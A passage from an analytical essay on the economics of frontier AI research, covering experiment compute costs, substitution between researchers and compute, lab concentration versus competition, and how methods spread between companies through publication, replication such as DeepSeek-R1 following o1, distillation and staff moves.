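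The innovations that took little compute also tend to be older. All eight from 2024 exceed the GPT-2 cap, seven of them by a factor of more than 60. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett estimates that the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4.

But companies can easily afford even the expensive tests. The largest total in the catalogue is 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, for a 2024 paper on training models to predict several words or word fragments at once. That costs about $1 million at Denain and Wu's rates. Barnett expects that if the trend continues, the median innovation that needs substantial computation will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or a little over $2 million at the same rates. A neolab with billions of dollars could afford that, though many university groups would struggle to.

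Finding and proving a successful idea takes more compute than the table shows, perhaps much more. Barnett counted only the compute reported in the papers, which leaves out failed ideas and early attempts. If nine ideas fail for each one that works, and each takes a similar amount of compute to test, a success takes ten times the listed amount. He also left out most of the later work that showed the methods held up at scale, though a few entries include some of it. The 2022 experiments on training models to fill in missing text used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP in its own test of the method.

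The catalogue also excludes methods that closed developers keep secret, which may have needed larger experiments, and post-training, which produced the reasoning models. However, Barnett points out that researchers used as much compute as they did partly because they had it. With less, they might have run smaller tests and stopped the bad ones sooner.

### How well researchers can replace compute

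A lab short of compute could try to make up for it with more or better researchers, who would choose experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by about σ%.

A simple production function shows what σ means for research. Let K be experiment compute, L research labour and F the resulting research effort, with equal weight on the two inputs:

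F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input, so that F is 1, and then hires ten times as many researchers without buying more compute.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 |

At σ = 0, the new researchers add nothing because they have no compute for their experiments. At σ = 0.5, they help, but they can't more than double the lab's output, however many it hires. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

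Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to measure how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

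The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. In a second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the frontier AI model, so each experiment takes more compute as AI models grow. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

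An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and labs respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Labs seem very willing to switch to the cheaper input, and σ is 2. Now suppose the frontier model also grows 100-fold over the same period. A frontier-size experiment becomes ten times more expensive relative to wages, but labs still run just as many per researcher, so σ is 0.

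Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every firm in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training. The exact fraction doesn't matter for σ, but holding it constant does, because the number of frontier-sized experiments then never changes in their data. The second estimate therefore depends entirely on changes in headcount, and they acknowledge that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

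They give one argument for preferring the second model. If the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the result, but it changes it completely. This is a weak test, because they calculate research compute by dividing training compute by three. The baseline estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of compute. With a different calculation, it falls to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements.

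Barnett's trend offers a rough outside check on the two models. If the first test of an idea had to keep pace with the frontier, its compute should have grown four- to fivefold a year, as training compute did, but it grew only about 2.5-fold. Early tests have therefore become larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to the frontier models they are meant to improve. This suggests that the compute needed for early tests grows at a rate somewhere between those the two models predict. The trend provides little evidence about validation, which the catalogue mostly leaves out.

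Nobody has settled the question since. Scher wrote in June 2026 that the public evidence doesn't establish how far compute limits frontier research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's result as a possibility and leaves a full treatment to later work. The answer will matter more if AI systems make research labour abundant. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers already run more experiments with the help of coding agents.

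σ determines how much research effort is lost when researchers and compute end up in different firms. Suppose two labs have 50 researchers each, but one has 80 units of compute and the other has 20. At σ = 0, their combined research effort is 50 + 20 = 70, and a merger would raise it to 100. At σ = 2.58, they already produce 98, so a merger would add almost nothing. These figures ignore any duplicated work.

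If the two labs had 50 units of compute each, a merger would not increase their combined output at any value of σ, because the formula assumes that a lab with half of every input produces half as much. That assumption is reasonable when researchers can make their experiments as small as they like, but fails when a test has a minimum size.

### When a test is too big for one lab

An industry with 100 units of experiment compute a year could have one lab that holds all of it or five labs that hold 20 units each. The number of tests they can complete depends on how much compute each test takes.

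| Cost of one test | One lab with 100 units | Five labs with 20 units each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 15 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 3 | 0 |

Concentrating compute helps discovery when tests are large and indivisible. If a validation run takes 2 units of compute, concentration makes no difference. If it takes 30, the single lab completes three runs, while the five labs complete none with the same total compute.

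The small labs could get around this by saving up their compute. After three years each would have had 60 units, enough for two tests, so the five together would have run ten, as many as the single lab. Their results would only be delayed, with none for the first 18 months. But saving up only works if the test doesn't come to need more compute in the meantime, and a test that must match the frontier does. The labs could also pool their compute for a test, but they would have to show each other their ideas.

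The cost of a convincing validation run isn't public, but the cost of a frontier training run gives an upper reference point. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million, based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, duration and price. SSI's $3 billion would pay for seven tests of that size if it spent the money on nothing else. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax could have paid for one with a year's R&D compute budget. If a test at one-hundredth of that scale is enough, it would cost about $4 million, and Z.ai's budget would cover more than 50.

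A merger among the five American frontier developers would do little to help them validate new ideas. Even xAI, which had the fewest chips of the five at the end of 2025, had enough to repeat GPT-4.5's training run more than 25 times a year if it used them for nothing else. Pooling compute would help firms the size of Z.ai or MiniMax more, but only with ideas that must be tested near full scale.

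## Whether dividing researchers among firms wastes or multiplies their work

Suppose the AI industry has a fixed number of researchers and enough compute for all of them. Dividing them among five companies instead of employing them all at one wastes effort if the separate groups would find the same things, but produces more if they would find different things. Economists study questions like this with an idea production function, a formula that links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new ideas.

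### The formula

The standard version comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time predicted that economies with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this. In the notation of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, his alternative is:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

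L is research effort, most simply measured as the number of researchers. A is the stock of existing knowledge, which for AI means how efficiently the best methods turn training compute into capability.

λ (returns to research effort) is the percentage rise in new ideas from 1% more research effort at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. At λ = 0.5, they find only 1.41 times as many, because they repeat some of each other's work.

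β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows. At β = 0, doubling knowledge doubles the output of new ideas, so a constant number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is above 0, steady growth requires more and more researchers.

λ and β are easy to confuse, because both can make research look less productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is evidence that ideas get harder to find over time, but how much harder depends on λ. If λ is 1, they have become 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.5, then 18 times as many researchers would find only 4.2 times as many ideas even if difficulty had stayed constant. Ideas have then become 4.2 times harder to find, and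 overlapping work accounts for the rest.

AI has the same problem. When growth is steady, the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that knowledge and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which makes the ratio about 1. But the data would look the same whether λ and β were both 0.25 or both 1. The ratio is also uncertain, since it would be about 2 if algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho judges.

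To estimate λ separately, economists would need to see a sudden change in research effort while knowledge stayed the same. An easier option is a survey that the paper proposes for a related purpose. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If a manager answered "1.4 times" for doubling both, λ inside that company would be about 0.5. The survey still wouldn't show how much the company's work overlaps with its rivals'.

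### One lab or five

Suppose λ is 0.5, existing knowledge is fixed, and one lab of 100 researchers finds √100 = 10 ideas a year. Five labs of 20 researchers would each find √20, or about 4.5. That makes about 22 discoveries in total, but some may be duplicates.

If no two labs find the same ideas, the field has 22 new ideas, more than twice as many as the single lab. This would happen if researchers mostly repeated the work of their own colleagues, perhaps because they share the same code, assumptions and managers. If all the labs draw on the same pool of ideas, dividing researchers among them makes no difference. The field still finds 10 different ideas, and the other 12 discoveries are repeats.

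Labs might also repeat each other's work only because they can't see it. In that case, a merger would let the researchers behind the 12 repeats look for new ideas instead, and the merged lab would find 22 ideas.

| Where researchers repeat work | Ideas from one lab of 100 | Different ideas from five labs of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only within labs | 10 | 22 |
| Across the whole field, whoever employs them | 10 | 10 |
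| Only between labs | 22 | 10 |

λ is 0.5 for the field as a whole in the last two rows, yet a merger does nothing in one and more than doubles output in the other. An estimate of λ for the whole industry therefore can't settle whether the industry should have one lab or five. Jones's formula includes only the total amount of research effort, so it can't settle this either.

A firm can build its models only with the ideas it knows, not with every idea in the field. If the five labs find different ideas but share nothing, each has 4.5 ideas to the single lab's 10, and their models will probably be worse. Let s, the spillover rate, be the share of rivals' new ideas that a firm learns and can use. Each firm's rivals have 17.9 ideas between them, so the firm matches the single lab when 4.5 + 17.9s = 10, or s = 31%. At higher rates, every firm does better than the single lab.

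If *n* equal firms find different ideas, the spillover rate needed is (n^λ − 1)/(n − 1). For five firms, this rate varies widely with λ.

| λ | Ideas from five labs, relative to one lab | Spillover rate at which each firm matches the single lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.3 times | 12% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 31% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 times | 59% |
| 1 | the same | 100% |

The more the firms' ideas overlap, the larger the share of the others' ideas each firm has to learn to match the single lab. If the five labs find 16 different ideas between them at λ = 0.5, each firm has to learn 48% of the ideas it didn't find itself. If they all draw on the same pool, it has to learn all of them. The next section covers how much AI firms learn from each other.

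Even in the best case, dividing researchers would not speed up progress forever. Jones's model implies that long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, so organising researchers better raises the level of efficiency but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, research effort grows threefold a year, and five labs that find different ideas share everything. At first they find ideas 2.2 times as fast as one lab would, but this advantage fades because they use up the easier ideas sooner. Their algorithmic efficiency is 2.3 times what one lab would have reached after one year and four times after three years, and the lead levels off at fivefold. When efficiency grows threefold a year, a fivefold lead is worth about a year and a half of progress.

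### Races and parallel attempts

The classic case against dividing research comes from models of patent races. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) analyzes firms that invest in the same invention when the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm ignores how its investment lowers its rivals' chances of winning, so too many firms enter the race. *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that when firms each pay for their own cost-cutting research, an industry can spend more on research than is best for society while each firm cuts its costs too little.

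Competition can waste research effort and still bring inventions sooner. In Loury's model, adding a rival makes each firm invest less, yet the invention arrives sooner on average because more firms are looking for it. This helps explain why people can agree that AI firms duplicate each other's work but disagree about whether fewer firms would slow progress. But the model allows total spending to rise as firms enter. If experienced AI researchers are scarce, a new firm has to hire many of them from existing labs, which slows the projects they leave.

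How much time a race between labs wastes depends on whether success comes from luck or from steady work. If an invention takes any lab exactly five years of work, five labs pursuing it will all finish together, and four of them will have added nothing. If discovery instead depends on luck, and each lab alone would take five years on average, five labs working independently will find the invention in one year on average. If the other four then learn the result and all five move on to the next problem, the field averages one discovery a year, the same rate as if each lab had worked on a different problem.

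Firms that see a rival's published patent know to stop working on the same invention, but AI developers often keep their methods secret. A lab that doesn't know its rival has succeeded will keep working until it finds the method itself, and will then be free to use it. Secrecy therefore makes duplicated research more wasteful for the field, and also gives each firm a reason to keep doing it.

Nelson (1961), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*, argued for trying several approaches at once. Early estimates of which design will work best are often badly wrong, and the early stages of development cost much less than the later ones. It can therefore be worthwhile to start several projects, learn from their early results, and drop the weaker ones before the expensive stages. If five approaches each have an independent 20% chance of working,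 the chance that at least one works is 67%.

AI research often fits these conditions, because a first test usually costs far less than a frontier training run. A developer can try many methods in small models before choosing which to scale up. Nelson's argument is much weaker for the final runs.

The argument also supports parallel projects more clearly than parallel firms. One large lab could try all five approaches and move its researchers to the best one, which separate firms can't easily do. Separate firms have the advantage if a single lab would reject some of the approaches, or if its projects tend to fail for the same reason. If all five approaches depend on one assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 20%. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, the sociologist James Evans makes a similar case for funding many smaller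 and "largely disconnected efforts", most of which will fail. Whether AI firms are disconnected enough for this to work depends on why they choose the same approaches, which a later section discusses.

### What drug companies gained from size

Drug discovery offers some of the best evidence on how research productivity varies with firm size. Henderson and Cockburn's *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (1996) used internal records from ten major pharmaceutical companies covering 1961 to 1990. The records separated spending and results by research programme, so the study could compare similar programmes in firms of different sizes. It found that larger research efforts were more productive.

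Henderson and Cockburn's 1993 working paper, *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, found no evidence of increasing returns to scale for either whole firms or individual programmes. A programme benefited instead from the company around it. It could share fixed costs with other programmes (economies of scale), use what they had learned (economies of scope), and make better use of discoveries from outside. According to AcaWiki's *Scale, scope, and spillovers*, most of the advantage came from scope, and it only became visible when the data were broken down by project.

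For AI, this suggests that a merger would help most if the two firms had different projects whose teams could learn from each other, and less if it just put more people on the same project. A large AI developer could, for instance, use a training method from its coding team in its work on mathematics, and both teams could share data and software.

But all ten companies were already large, so the study compares big firms with bigger ones. It doesn't show how a neolab would perform, or whether the gains continue once a firm is as large and varied as Google. Firms may also differ for reasons other than size. Henderson and Cockburn found that slow changes in the mix of research projects explained a significant part of the productivity differences that earlier studies had attributed to the firms themselves.

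The same ten companies provide a test of the patent-race models. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson found that drug firms were more productive when their rivals were getting good results. They interpreted this as evidence that knowledge spread between companies. If the firms had been competing for a fixed pool of discoveries, one firm's success would have left less for the others. Firms' research spending was also only weakly related to their rivals' spending, after accounting for events that affected everyone. That counts against the simplest models, in which each firm matches its rivals' spending, although Cockburn and Henderson note that it doesn't rule out strategic behaviour.

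This makes the most pessimistic view of duplication unlikely for drug discovery, but the correlation could have another explanation. A scientific breakthrough can open a new area and make every firm in it more productive, even if the firms learn nothing from each other. The same could happen in AI when a larger supply of chips makes new experiments possible for everyone.

Drug companies also had an unusually large body of public research to draw on. *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cockburn and Henderson, 2001) reports that public spending on research in the field nearly equalled private spending in the United States. The most productive firms rewarded scientists for their standing among academic researchers, which encouraged the scientists to keep up with published work. AI developers also use academic research, but the frontier firms keep many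 of their methods secret, so they may repeat each other's work more than drug companies did.

### Small teams and large teams

People often cite research on team size as evidence that small organisations have the more original ideas. The largest study is by Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), who analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to measure whether a work had started something new or developed existing ideas, so they looked at what later authors cited alongside it. Their disruption score is:

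D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here *i* is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its sources, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the sources. If 60 later works cite the paper alone, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the sources, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score of 1 means all of these later works cite the paper without its sources, and a score of −1 means they all cite both. Papers that won Nobel prizes rank on average among the 2% most disruptive.

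As teams grew from one member to 50, disruption fell steadily, by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. Yet the ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited. Small teams drew more on older and less popular work and often waited longer for recognition, while large teams tended to build on recent successes.

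The pattern also held when Wu and colleagues compared papers the same person wrote in teams of different sizes, so differences between the people who join large and small teams can't fully explain it. But people choose their teams partly according to the project. A researcher with a strange new idea may work on it alone because nobody else wants to join, in which case the small team didn't cause the originality.

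The finding is also a weak guide to AI because, although it held in 90% of disciplines, engineering and computer science were the consistent exceptions. Wu and colleagues point out that these fields publish mainly in conference proceedings, while their database of papers covers only journals. That gap in the data could explain the exceptions, but the papers still provide little support for the claim in computer science, the field that includes AI. The software projects do show the pattern, although they date from 2011 to 2014, and the study counted copying a project's code as a citation.

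A team is also much smaller than a firm. Eight people at Google wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the most important idea in modern language models. If small teams are what matters, a merged firm could keep them. The study would be evidence against mergers only if merged firms usually combined their teams.

Wu and colleagues conclude that science needs both small and large teams, because large teams build on the successes of small ones. AI firms can divide the work in the same way, as when other companies scaled up Google's Transformer, but that depended on Google publishing it.

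### When a second lab repeats the first

Even exact repetition has some value, because research results are often wrong. Suppose one in ten promising ideas will work at full scale. A small test gives a positive result for 80% of the ideas that will work, but also for 20% of those that won't. After one positive test, an idea has a 31% chance of working. If a second lab tests it independently and also gets a positive result, the chance rises to 64%. If full-scale validation costs a hundred times as much as a small test, the second test is well worth its cost.

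Each further repetition adds less. A third positive result raises the chance to 88%, a fourth to 97% and a fifth to 99%, so the fifth lab to run the same test has probably wasted its time.

These figures hold only if the labs make independent mistakes. If both use the same misleading benchmark, both could be wrong, and the second result would be weak evidence for the first. Two teams in one company can also check each other, but they are more likely to share code, data and a manager who wants the idea to succeed. Separate firms are therefore somewhat better at checking each other, though less so if they hire from the same places and copy the same published recipe.

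DeepMind's Chinchilla study is a good example of one lab usefully revisiting another's work. It corrected OpenAI's earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Someone counting duplicated projects might have classed the study as a repeat, since OpenAI already had an answer.

Testing an idea can also take more compute than discovering it. By Barnett's figures, DeepSeek used more compute to test the method of training models to fill in missing text than its inventors had used in their experiments. DeepSeek's test was useful partly because the original work was public, so DeepSeek could compare results. When two firms test an idea in secret, neither can check its result against the other's. Both use compute on the test, and each firm's promising idea still has only a 31% chance of working.

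## How ideas pass from one AI company to another

In the earlier example of five labs whose discoveries never overlap, with returns to research effort of 0.5, each lab matched a single merged lab if it learned 31% of what its rivals found. Whether AI companies learn that much depends on how ideas travel between them. Developers publish methods, researchers change employers, companies release the weights of their models, and rivals train their own models on a better model's answers. Sometimes researchers work out how to do something after learning only that another company has done it.

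Each route carries something different. A paper can give everyone a complete method on the same day, but the developer chooses what to include and when to publish. Open weights let anyone run, adjust and inspect a finished model, but they don't reveal the training data or the experiments that failed. Researchers who change employers know about those failures, so the new employer can avoid repeating them. Training on the answers of a rival's model transfers some of its skills, but not the methods that produced them. News contains almost no detail, but it shows rivals where to put their effort.

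### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case is the replication of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, because the company that matched it published its own method. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), gave only the general approach. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

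OpenAI did not disclose its training algorithm, its way of scoring answers or its compute. It published a few full chains of reasoning as examples, but users saw only summaries, and OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the rest.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases a preview version |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek previews a reasoning model of its own |
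| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the base model for R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper on its method |

R1 came out a little over four months after o1's announcement. The next day, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called it the true replication of o1.

The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a fairly simple procedure. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program checks whether the final answer is correct, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Each answer then receives a score relative to the other 15:

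relative score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek also rewarded answers in the right format, but at this stage it gave the model no human examples of good reasoning. The share of AIME problems the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

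That version, R1-Zero, produced output that was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. The two were close overall. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found o1 ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks that had scores for both models. The largest gap was in factual recall, where o1 answered 47% of questions correctly and R1 30%.

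Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. The tenfold difference is mostly between the two base models, because the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that later training added relatively little. It is therefore weak evidence of how much compute DeepSeek needed to copy the reasoning method. Outsiders cannot compare the compute used for the reasoning training itself either, because Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses R1 as a baseline for guessing what o1 needed.

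R1's reasoning stage was cheap. Epoch AI first estimated that it took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million, on top of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. V3's pre-training took about 2.7 million chip-hours, so turning it into a reasoning model added less than 6% to that number. These figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments, some of which DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model before trying the full-size one.

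### What DeepSeek needed from OpenAI

DeepSeek was able to follow o1 within four months partly because much of the groundwork already existed. It had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in 2024, and other researchers had published papers on similar training over the previous year. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek had gradually developed most of the ingredients during 2024, and that most of the difficulty was in building a strong, cheap base model. Because DeepSeek already had such a model, it gained much more from the news about o1 than a company without one would have.

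*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published a small-scale version of R1's method on 25 January, five days after R1 came out. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and only 8,000 mathematics problems. Given the short gap, they had probably begun before they could read DeepSeek's paper. If several groups were already close to the same idea, some of what looks like copying was independent discovery.

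DeepSeek may also have learned from American models directly. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI claimed in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that DeepSeek had used those models' outputs to train both V3 and R1. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of this data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies that DeepSeek added such answers on purpose. R1-Zero's large gains came from its own trial and error. But reinforcement learning works better on a better base model, and answers from American models could have improved the base.

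Another problem with the four-month gap is that it starts from o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished the model some time earlier, so its real lead was longer. On the other hand, a competitor can replicate a model well before releasing its own. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning models working within about two weeks of the announcement, although Anthropic didn't release one until February 2025.

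### AlphaFold 2 from an outline

The replication of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a cleaner test of how much it helps to know only the outline of a method. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had come fairly close to its performance with a system called RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design, including its use of attention, the mechanism at the core of the Transformer, but not its detailed architecture or training methods. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

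On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold used an estimated 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half as much as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind's outline was enough for RoseTTAFold to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but closing the ten-point gap may have required details that DeepMind hadn't yet revealed.

Both cases involve a famous result that rivals had strong reasons to match. An unannounced improvement in data filtering probably spreads more slowly, because outsiders don't know there is a result to match.

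### Training on a rival's answers

DeepSeek's experiments show how much a model can learn from a stronger one's answers. The company trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 800,000 examples, most of which came from R1's training process. The table shows their scores on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used for each piece of text | AIME | GPQA |
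|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, compared with 14.8 trillion in V3's pre-training. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on text, so an outsider with the same text could have done it too, which helps explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. Epoch AI instead describes the training as distillation in the strict sense, in which the smaller model learns from the probabilities the larger one assigns to every possible next token.

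The compute that distillation saves on one test can exaggerate what a company gains overall. Epoch AI found that distillation from R1 cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. The evidence across many tasks is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the "mini" models are often weaker on factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several times the compute across a broad range of tasks.

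Some companies seem to collect this data on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs. The September 2026 advisory also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. It claims that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes their development much faster and cheaper.

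These accusations come from competitors and a rival government. ITPro's *What is AI distillation* reports that China's commerce ministry denied them and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". In one reported case, Thinking Machines, an American neolab, used several outside models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a *South China Morning Post* story cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

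Distillation spreads capability more than ideas. A company that trains on Claude's answers gets a better model but doesn't learn how Anthropic built Claude, so it is hardly closer to building its successor. It may still contribute more to progress than it otherwise would, because it can use the compute it saves for its own experiments.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI examines whether companies with about a tenth of the frontier developers' compute can keep up with them. The smaller companies could invent better methods faster, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one. If both get the same efficiency gain, the larger one still has about ten times as much effective compute.

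The essay gives one good argument that smaller companies might innovate faster. They have little compute, which gives them a reason to use it efficiently, and a risky method costs much less if it fails in a small training run than in a large one. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm and its method for reducing the memory a model needs both support this argument. But larger companies can run more experiments, pay more for researchers and gain more from methods whose benefits depend on scale. On balance, Epoch AI thinks the larger companies probably innovate faster.

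Replication helps large companies as well as small labs. Large companies read academic papers and study open models, and researchers move between small and large labs in both directions. Even a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would need time to use it. If its training run took three months, the leader would have three more months to improve. Copying might also let followers spend less on experiments, but Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai conflict and don't settle whether it does.

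Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three routes, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. But distillation works less well as the student model shrinks, and it can produce models that do better on benchmarks than in general use. Developers can also limit it by keeping their best models from the public. Broad reasoning ability probably still requires a company to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

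If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, for example, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would compete as if it had 40%. With training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, the remaining gap would equal seven months of growth instead of 18. Seven months is also the average lag of Chinese models since 2023, but the match proves little, because a threefold saving would leave a gap of almost ten months and a sixfold saving about four.

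The essay doesn't rule out that smaller companies could catch up, especially after a breakthrough as large as reasoning. R1 matched o1 on several tests with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. How much a remaining gap matters depends on the use. In an example from Fogelson and colleagues, an engineer who wants reliable code for tasks of a few hours will eventually notice little difference between the leader and a follower, while an engineer who wants the longest task a model can manage may keep noticing a difference.

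### Researchers who change employers

Researchers have moved quickly between large AI companies and new ones, in both directions. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees, Verdict reports. By October, one co-founder had returned to Meta. In January 2026, another co-founder and Thinking Machines' chief technology officer left for OpenAI. In less than a year, people had carried knowledge from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, and from there to Meta and back to OpenAI.

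When a researcher moves to another AI company, both companies can use the methods the researcher brings, but the old one loses the researcher's future work. A move that breaks up a productive team could even slow progress overall.

Meta made the most expensive attempt to buy expertise this way. In mid-2025 it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta also tried to buy Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. After both attempts failed, it hired a co-founder from each.

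In April 2026, Epoch AI still thought it was too early to judge the results of the campaign. By mid-November, Meta ranked third among developers on Arena. The new researchers' knowledge may have helped, but so may Meta's stock of AI chips, which was one of the largest in the world. Meta also lost people, including its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who left to found a company that works on a different approach to AI.

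When a company makes large offers to attract staff, other companies raise pay to keep theirs, so employees who leave gain more but also give up more. Verdict suggests that even well-funded startups struggle to match what Meta can pay. If so, competition over pay draws people and their knowledge towards the richest companies.

### Non-competes and secrecy

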